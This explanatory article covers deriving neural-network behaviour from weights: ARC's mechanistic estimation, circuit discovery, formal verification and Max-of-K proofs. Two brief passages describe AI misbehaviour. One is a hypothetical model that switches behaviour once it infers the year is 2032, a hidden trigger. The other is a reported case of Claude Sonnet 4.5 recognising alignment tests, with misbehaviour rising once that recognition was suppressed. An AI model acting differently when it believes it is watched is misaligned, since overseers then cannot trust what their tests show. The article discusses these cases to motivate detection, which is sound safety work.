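# Deductive explanations of neural networks: can a model's behaviour be derived from its weights?

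## What does it mean to derive a network's behaviour from its weights?

A deductive explanation of a neural network is an argument from the network's weights and a description of its inputs to a conclusion about its behaviour. The conclusion might be that the network answers correctly on at least 95 per cent of inputs, or that its average output is about 2. The argument does not generalise from the network's outputs on a sample of inputs. The idea belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Its main developer is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests. Jason Gross and colleagues have pursued a stricter version that uses computer-assisted proofs.

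### Networks, inputs and averages

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients, called weights, and adds up the products to produce one entry in a new list. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear function to each entry, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This kind of network is called a multilayer perceptron. With one hidden layer, it computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them gradually until the network does its task well.

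Running a network on one input (a forward pass) is already a deduction of what it does on that input. The weights and the input are the premises, and the output follows from them by calculation.

The difficulty begins with statements about many inputs, which need an input distribution, a rule for how likely each input is. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use standard Gaussian inputs, where every entry is drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, train small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with all sequences of four equally likely. Two useful averages over such a distribution are the expected loss, which is the average score from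 a function that measures how bad each output is, and the accuracy, which is the share of inputs the network answers correctly.

The networks that Gross and colleagues trained have 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. A computer can run a network on all of them, which proves its accuracy. The average over 151 networks was 99.92 per cent. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because that was the longest length at which they could still run every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of length four, and there are infinitely many possible Gaussian inputs. A claim about what a network does in general therefore nearly always covers inputs that nobody will ever run.

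The usual way around this is sampling, also called Monte Carlo, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, also depends on sampling. The error of a sampled average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs.

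### One neuron, by formula and by sampling

A neuron with two inputs, a and b, and weights 3 and 4 outputs ReLU(3a + 4b). If a and b are independent standard Gaussians, what is the average output?

1. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. So 3a + 4b has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, which makes it 5 times a standard Gaussian g.
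2. Multiplying by a positive number does not change which values are negative, so ReLU(5g) = 5·ReLU(g).
3. The mean of ReLU(g) is the integral of g times the bell-curve density from zero upwards, which comes to 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
4. The neuron's mean output is therefore 5/√(2π), about 1.99.

We could also estimate the mean by drawing 10,000 random pairs, computing the output for each and taking the average. The output has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the average has a standard error of about 0.03, and a typical run might return 1.97 or 2.02. A million pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.003. The formula is exact and takes only a few operations. It also shows, as samples from the original neuron could not, that the mean depends on the weights only through √(3² + 4²), so a neuron with weights 3 and −4, or 5 and 0, has the same mean.

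Wu and colleagues compare the general problem to a definite integral, which can be approximated by sampling but is better evaluated in closed form when a closed form exists. Larger networks usually don't have one. A neuron's output after the ReLU is no longer Gaussian (in the example it is exactly zero half the time), and neurons in the same layer share inputs. The next layer therefore sums skewed, correlated quantities, and the exact average soon becomes intractable. It is still possible to describe each layer's activity approximately and carry that description forward through the weights. Wu and colleagues compare a good approximation of this sort to a series that converges quickly to the integral.

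### Reasoning from samples and reasoning from structure

Sampling is a legitimate form of induction. Random draws are representative with high probability, which is why the estimate from the 10,000 pairs is so close to 1.99. ARC's objection is that the person sampling does not learn why the result holds. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes the inference this way: an output was large on one input, so whatever made it large is probably present on others too, though nobody has identified what it was. ARC's rule forbids that step unless one can give the reason the finding carries over from one input to another.

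The rule is strict. In an example from *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025), a network takes strings of n bits, and a crude first analysis yields only an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then runs the network on a hundred different strings and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an average of 1, but a deductive estimate has to be 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish only those hundred outputs and give no deductive reason to revise the estimate for any other. With n = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the network outputs 1 on every string, the deductive estimate is about as wrong as it could be, and stays wrong until someone supplies the structural reason. The approach relies heavily on ARC's conjecture that a short explanation exists in every such case.

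Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the rule a more general form in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC's word for estimates that obey it is "mechanistic". Winer's working definition is that one may never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, and this holds for any object, including the network's parts. It bars, for instance, the following inferences:

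- from a low loss on 100 random inputs to a low average loss;
- from a correlation between a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8, observed on 100 sampled inputs, to a correlation over the whole distribution;
- from the same correlation, observed on 100 samples of a calculated description of layer 4, to a correlation in general;
- from the average of 100 samples of some elaborate object, which someone has properly derived from the network, to that object's true average.

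The bans on sampling from a calculated layer or a derived object prevent someone from deriving only the first few layers, sampling from the result and calling the whole procedure a derivation.

A mechanistic estimate may use randomness, which Winer illustrates with an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Sampling evaluates λ at m random points and divides the total by m. The mechanistic estimate presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated, so it starts with a guess of 0. It may then evaluate λ at the same m random points, but it must divide the total by 2³⁰, since each known value fixes only its own term in the sum.

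Suppose that 1,000 points give a total of 40. Sampling then gives an estimate of 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average will be about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, in size. The severe rule is then off by only about 0.00003, whereas a sampled average from 1,000 points is typically off by 0.03. When Winer wrote, in June 2026, nobody had proved that the values keep cancelling this well as the range grows. That would follow, up to small factors, from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

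The simple test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered earlier, whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, is therefore only roughly right, as ARC acknowledged at the time. The distinction depends on how much weight the conclusion gives the samples. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and warns readers that they will not come away with a complete sense of it. Hilton reports that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most cases but cannot yet state the criterion formally enough for outsiders to apply it. This is a weakness because ARC's central conjecture uses the word. Until the term is defined precisely, outsiders have to rely on ARC's judgement about whether a borderline algorithm counts.

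### Strict proof and heuristic argument

A deductive explanation is either a strict proof or a heuristic argument. In a strict proof, every step follows from the ones before, and the result is usually a bound. Gross and colleagues, for example, prove statements of the form "the expected accuracy is at least b". A heuristic argument may fill gaps with default assumptions, chiefly that two quantities are unrelated until someone shows a link between them. Its result is a best guess, which further evidence about the network's structure can overturn.

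The single neuron shows how much a proof and a heuristic argument can differ. Suppose now that a and b are each standard Gaussian, but we don't know how they are related. If b always equals a, the neuron computes ReLU(7a) and its mean is 2.79. If b always equals −a, it computes ReLU(−a) and its mean is 0.40. These are the largest and smallest possible means, so a proof can establish only that the mean is between 0.40 and 2.79. A heuristic argument based on a presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1.99. If we then learn that a and b are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of one half, the estimate rises to 2.43.

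In a real network, a and b would be the outputs of earlier neurons, and there would be thousands of them. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs will fail at this scale because they must assume the worst about every interaction, including those that don't affect what the network does. A heuristic explanation avoids this problem by giving up the guarantee that a proof provides. How safe it is to rely on the explanation then depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for structure that would violate its default assumptions.

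The heuristic kind can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a logician might object to calling it deductive. The usage comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which argues that much the same process of deduction that yields proofs can also yield uncertain estimates. In the paper's main examples, the presumption of independence is the only step that is not strictly valid. The paper also distinguishes heuristic arguments from experiments and Monte Carlo simulation, because a heuristic argument gives a reason why the answer should be right unless some overlooked structure changes it. The argument for the 1.99 above gives such a reason, unlike an average over 10,000 runs.

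### Where the proposal comes from

Mathematicians reasoned this way long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which calls this "deductive estimation", cites Erdős and Ulam's 1971 heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem and Terence Tao's 2012 statement of the presumption of independence. Neyman found plenty of such arguments but little work on the rules that govern them. Christiano and colleagues tried to supply those rules in a 2022 paper, with machine learning as an intended application. ARC also supported the work of Gross and colleagues on proofs.

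Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, set out the motive that August. We can measure how often a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano finds this odd by the standards of other sciences. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, or primes turn up at an unexpected rate, people in essentially every case come to understand why well enough that their analysis roughly matches the measurement. Language models are also computations that behave in surprising ways, but no comparable account of them exists.

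The complaint stems from a concern about safety. If nobody knows why a model works, nobody can tell which change in its inputs would make it stop working. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves impeccably until it infers from its inputs that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Tests would catch this only if the testers could fake documents from 2032 convincingly enough to trigger the change. The weights would already contain this branch, however, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) expresses the hope that good enough estimates from the weights would expose it during training, even if the model looked harmless on every training input. Christiano's case for pursuing this depends on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable.

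## How does this differ from finding circuits and running experiments on a network?

Most researchers who study the inside of neural networks work by experiment. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Its typical result is a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections, with an account of how they produce a particular behaviour. Like a derivation, a circuit explains outputs by what happens inside the network. But researchers usually find circuits by generalising from runs of the network at nearly every stage.

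### How researchers establish a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how small language models trained on Python code close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The models are transformers, like most language models. Their layers of neurons alternate with attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

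The work starts with a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour. Here the prompts come in two versions that differ only in whether the opening quotation mark is single or double. They are a sample of the contexts in which a string might need closing, so a result applies to other contexts only if the model handles them the same way.

Next, researchers look for the components responsible. In an ablation, they overwrite a component's activation (the number it outputs) with zero or an average, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Gao and colleagues used the component's average over the training text. In activation patching, researchers run the network on an original prompt and on an altered one that calls for a different answer, then copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. The component's score is the share of the lost lead that the copying restores. Suppose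 the original answer leads its rival by 3 points on the original prompt and trails by 1 on the altered one. If patching a component restores a lead of 2, its score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Researchers usually average such scores over many prompts, so the result is a sampled estimate. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to these tests, warns that the score depends on the choice of prompts. A high score also does not establish that the component is sufficient, or rule out that some other set of components would do as well.

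Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To get units that are easier to interpret, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends on the text on which they recorded the activations, and the combination only approximates the original pattern.

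Researchers then label the parts, typically by collecting the inputs that activate a component most strongly and describing what those inputs have in common. In doing so, they generalise from the inputs they looked at. Gao and colleagues called one neuron in their circuit a "quote detector". When they checked their labels against the whole training distribution, they found that only some of the components had exactly one meaning.

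The last step is to test the whole circuit. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything outside it, and necessary if deleting the circuit destroys the behaviour. Both results hold only for the prompts tested.

Each intervention is as rigorous as a forward pass, since it establishes what one change does on one input. Extending that result to inputs nobody ran is induction, and ARC's rule restricts this step.

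### Testing a whole hypothesis by resampling

Causal scrubbing is the experimental method closest to a deductive explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced it as a way to grade interpretations. It requires researchers to say which differences between inputs matter to each component and which don't.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron affects the closing mark only by encoding whether the opening mark was single or double. Then its activation on one prompt should be interchangeable with its activation on any other prompt that has the same opening mark. The researchers pick such a prompt at random and swap in its activation. For components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, they swap in activations from prompts chosen at random from all prompts. After making all the swaps at once, they compare the network's average performance with its original performance. A large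 drop means the hypothesis left out something that the network's performance depends on.

A heuristic argument also needs a complete list of what matters, since it treats everything off the list as unrelated by default. It calculates a consequence from the list, whereas causal scrubbing tests the list by comparing two averages over sampled inputs and sampled swaps. A hypothesis that omitted the switch in Hilton's 2032 example could get a perfect score from causal scrubbing if none of the sampled inputs triggered the switch.

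*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network's low-level details. The theory precisely defines the standard for tests of faithfulness, but researchers still have to estimate from samples how closely a large network meets that standard.

### Modular addition, by two methods

The best-known success of reverse-engineering is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so sampling hardly matters. The network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs. It first memorised these and then, after about 10,000 passes through them, abruptly became accurate on the rest, a phenomenon called grokking.

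Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
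4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies. With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is barely distinguishable from 1. Different frequencies favour different wrong answers, so adding them leaves the right answer well ahead.

The network relied on five frequencies, and some of the evidence for this came directly from the weights. The table of weights from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. Verifying this requires no inputs. Other evidence came from activations. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neuron layer along the ten matching directions, they found the predicted sines and cosines of a+b, which explained over 90 per cent of the variance in each direction. Ablations provided further evidence. Removing every component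 of the output except those at the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, whereas removing the ten directions from the neuron layer raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

The missing deduction here mainly concerns the neuron layer rather than unseen inputs, since a computer can run all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues observed that the products in step 2 come out of this layer, and showed by fitting curves that most neurons behave like the required formulas. They did not calculate from the incoming weights why a layer of ReLUs should produce those products. Later work on proofs for modular addition had to supply that calculation.

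The explanation was also less general than it looked. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which the researchers named the Clock, while those with attention fixed at a constant used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which works inside the circle.

On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, the points halfway between 10 and 3 and halfway between 11 and 2 both lie in the direction of half past twelve. The point halfway between 8 and 5 is on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and in general the line through the centre and the midpoint gives the sum. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs together, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLUs provide easily, since |z| =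 ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). It works poorly for pairs on opposite sides of the face, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction.

The formulas for the output scores show the difference:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor lowers the Pizza's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent, although it described the wrong algorithm. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken that as partial confirmation. The network's accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are far apart on one circle can be closer together on a circle with different spacing.

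Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention. Many networks learned neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that there is a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Even if that is right, predicting when a particular network will fail still requires knowing which version it runs. A derivation's premises are the weights of the network in question, so it cannot assume that this network uses the Clock because another one does.

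### Does a behaviour have only one explanation?

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria identify only one explanation even for the same network. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit.

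They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network whose states responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables did. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

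As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and the test for circuits is lenient. A group of neurons that can compute XOR by itself passes even if the full network makes little use of it. Stricter criteria would eliminate some of the candidates, though Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one. It can also be unclear which connections belong to a circuit in a language model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. For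 two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

This is a serious problem for circuit claims. Each attributes the behaviour to particular parts working in a particular way, and 45,543 such claims cannot all be right. A strict derivation only has to show that a conclusion follows from the weights, so two derivations of the same bound can both be valid, just as a theorem can have two proofs. Heuristic arguments are more vulnerable to this problem, since two of them can start from the same weights, use different structure and reach different estimates.

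### What the experiments can do

The strongest argument for experiments is that they work on the models people use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. A team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, uses this case to argue that partial understanding is often enough. It also credits sparse autoencoders with revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

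Experiments also produce explanations that people can read, and researchers can design networks to make those explanations easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Averaged over 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

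The quotation circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find where the string opened and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues deduced a model's behaviour from its circuit for closing nested lists. The model estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a "bracket detector" over all the preceding text. Averaging over more text dilutes the signal from each bracket, so they predicted that the model would make errors on long lists. It did, even with the whole network in place, and so did dense models of similar ability. Sampling from short lists would not have revealed this. The researchers found the mechanism partly by experiment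 and confirmed the prediction by running the model, but they derived the prediction from the circuit's structure, which is the kind of reasoning ARC wants.

Later work suggests that the gain in readability extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models had individual explanations, far more than in dense models. However, sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. One possible way around the inefficiency is to train a sparse model alongside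 an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations, but the results so far are preliminary.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025 researchers argued openly about whether complete understanding was still worth pursuing. DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes disappointment with the progress of such ambitious work, including the team's own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. The team had also expected classifiers built on their features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Ablation experiments understate what a component does, because other components compensate when it is ablated. The team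 now judges its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a safety goal, and starts with the simplest method that might pass them.

Leo Gao replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. The debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. Understanding why a safety method works also gives some warning of when it will stop working on a new kind of model. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, and recommends weaker tests that researchers can tighten as they make progress.

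Critics have attacked both approaches. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour and rests on a flawed assumption. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study a model's internals put in a lot of effort and then have to compete with methods that ignore those internals, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding.

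ARC's programme is on the ambitious side, like Gao's, because ARC wants an account good enough to replace observation. But Gao wants people to understand the network, whereas ARC would accept a derivation that only a computer could follow. ARC also differs in having a simple numerical test, based on whether an estimate made from the weights is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. This test meets the pragmatists' demand for objective feedback, but not their demand for results on current models. Wu and colleagues worked on random networks, and one trained network that ARC has tried to explain in full has only 432 parameters.

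A commenter on Gao's essay raised a difficulty that also applies to ARC. To be sure of an answer about a network, one has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that would change the answer, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. Heuristic arguments might help, but the commenter had become less hopeful about them because of self-repair and because some attention heads push against the correct answer. In both cases parts of the network are linked, so assuming by default that they are unrelated would give a bad estimate. ARC can address the limit on human memory by leaving the detail to a computer. Self-repair is also less misleading for a derivation than for an ablation, because a derivation doesn't disturb the network. But the derivation still has to find the links and account for them, and nobody has shown how to do that at the scale of a language model.

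### An empirical science of a formal object

The experimental method also has a principled defence. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability "the strange science". A neural network is a formal object, like those of algebra, because it is a deterministic function whose every weight is known. Yet researchers study it as biologists study an organism, by observing it, forming conjectures and trying to refute them. They use observation to understand a piece of mathematics, which is the reverse of what physicists do.

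Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that complete knowledge of the weights has not brought understanding of the system. The variables that matter are generally not individual neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. A good explanation must also be "explanatorily faithful", meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This is a stricter demand than matching outputs, and would rule out many of the rival accounts that Méloux and colleagues counted. But it applies over a distribution of data, so on a large network researchers would again have to check it on samples. (A companion paper compares explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity.)

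This describes current practice accurately, but it does not show that the practice has to stay that way. Number theorists also experiment on formal objects, computing millions of cases to find a pattern, and then look for a reason the pattern holds in the cases they did not compute. ARC wants interpretability to take that second step. The two positions also depend on different conjectures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, while ARC's two bets do not require the explanations to be readable.

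Other researchers want to make the experimental approach more rigorous without replacing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience, which also struggles to infer a complex system's mechanisms from observations, and proposes five principles for doing so. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) addresses the tendency of published circuits to remain isolated findings, with no common language for deciding whether two of them show the same mechanism. It describes each circuit by what its components do according to causal experiments and by a set of logical rules about its structure. A program learns the rules by inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. Researchers can then check formally whether one rule is a more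 general version of another. The rules carried over to models of other sizes and families.

The proposal uses formal logic, but it reasons in the opposite direction from ARC. It generalises its rules from circuits that researchers found by experiment, so a rule that fits every known circuit is still a conjecture about a new network.

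## Can a network's behaviour be proved, and at what cost?

A strict proof establishes what a network does on inputs that nobody has run, which a circuit found by experiment cannot do. Computers already produce such proofs routinely for some networks and some properties. It is difficult to find a proof that is informative and also takes a practical amount of computation. Proving that a network is at least 0 per cent accurate takes no computation, but it is uninformative because every network meets that bound.

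### Why proofs are expensive

The simplest proof runs the network on every input, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers instead of four, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

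The alternative is to reason about many inputs together. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so one simple formula describes it exactly for every input that produces that pattern. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Most of these patterns never occur for any input, but it is hard to find out which ones can.

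Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built on the same idea as this proof. Each problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when this condition holds and 0 when it fails. A network can add up one such term for each condition and use a few more neurons to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The sum can then reach the number of conditions exactly when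 all the conditions can hold together.

Exact averages are harder still to compute. In the same network, the share of 0/1 inputs that reach the maximum equals the share of choices that satisfy every condition, so calculating it requires counting the solutions, not just finding one.

These results are for the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 true-or-false variables each.

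### Bounds that loosen with depth

Verification tools avoid checking most of the cases by calculating with bounds. The crudest method calculates a range of possible values for every neuron, using the ranges from the previous layer. These ranges can be much wider than the values the neurons can actually take, as a small example shows.

Suppose each layer takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes 1 − 2|x|, using two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The result also lies between −1 and 1, so the true range stays the same at any depth. The crude method bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 and adds these ranges, which allows |x| to be as large as 2 and puts the output between −3 and 1. This range is too wide because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs are never on together. Each later layer starts from the previous layer's inflated range, so the lower limit falls to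 −7 after two layers, −15 after three and −2,047 after ten, although the true minimum is still −1. We could get an exact answer by treating every on-off pattern separately, but the number of straight pieces in the function doubles with each layer and reaches 1,024 after ten.

Better tools bound each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and the total is at most 1, which is the true maximum. In this example, linear bounds recover the exact range at every depth.

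In most networks, linear bounds still leave some slack. If the slack is too large to settle the question, the tool picks a ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It drops the cases it can settle and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, but good bounds often settle the question after only a few splits.

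### What verification tools can prove

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scored by proving the property or finding an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the best tools of the previous year, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

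Some properties can be proved even for large networks. The largest one in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. But each property is local, requiring only that the network's classification of one particular image stay the same when certain pixels change by small amounts.

Proofs that cover all or a large part of the input space exist mainly for networks with few inputs. One well-known set of 45 networks advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. Some of the 186 problems about these networks originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

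Transformers are harder to verify. The competition included two small image transformers, with roughly 70,000 parameters each, and tested properties that had to hold when every pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the test is unlikely to expose a faulty proof.

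Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One such network classified 85 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer would stay correct under pixel changes of up to 2/255 for only 60 per cent of the photographs, and it reached no result for another 14 per cent within 1,000 seconds.

Unlike these properties, a statement such as "correct on at least 95 per cent of all inputs" both covers the whole input distribution and allows for some errors. Gross and colleagues set out to prove such statements using knowledge of how a particular network works, whereas most earlier verification methods relied only on the network's architecture.

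### The Max-of-K proofs

Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting for testing whether proof can improve on brute force. Their transformers have one layer, with a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. The head gives each number in the sequence a weight, then copies information from each position, scales it by that position's weight, and adds up the results.

The researchers first reverse-engineered one network by the usual experimental methods and then confirmed the account on all 151. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or roughly 3.5. In the sequence 30, 30, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 54 per cent of the attention, more than the three 30s combined. The last number in the sequence also has a direct path to the output that bypasses the head, but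 this path makes almost no difference.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, which the researchers prove once by hand, that for every network of this architecture, a certain program returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one network's weights. If the program returns 0.95, the network is at least 95 per cent accurate. The interpretation guides the program's design, but the theorem does not assume that the interpretation is true. If a network works in some other way, the program returns a low number, but the guarantee still holds. The record is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of computation in it.

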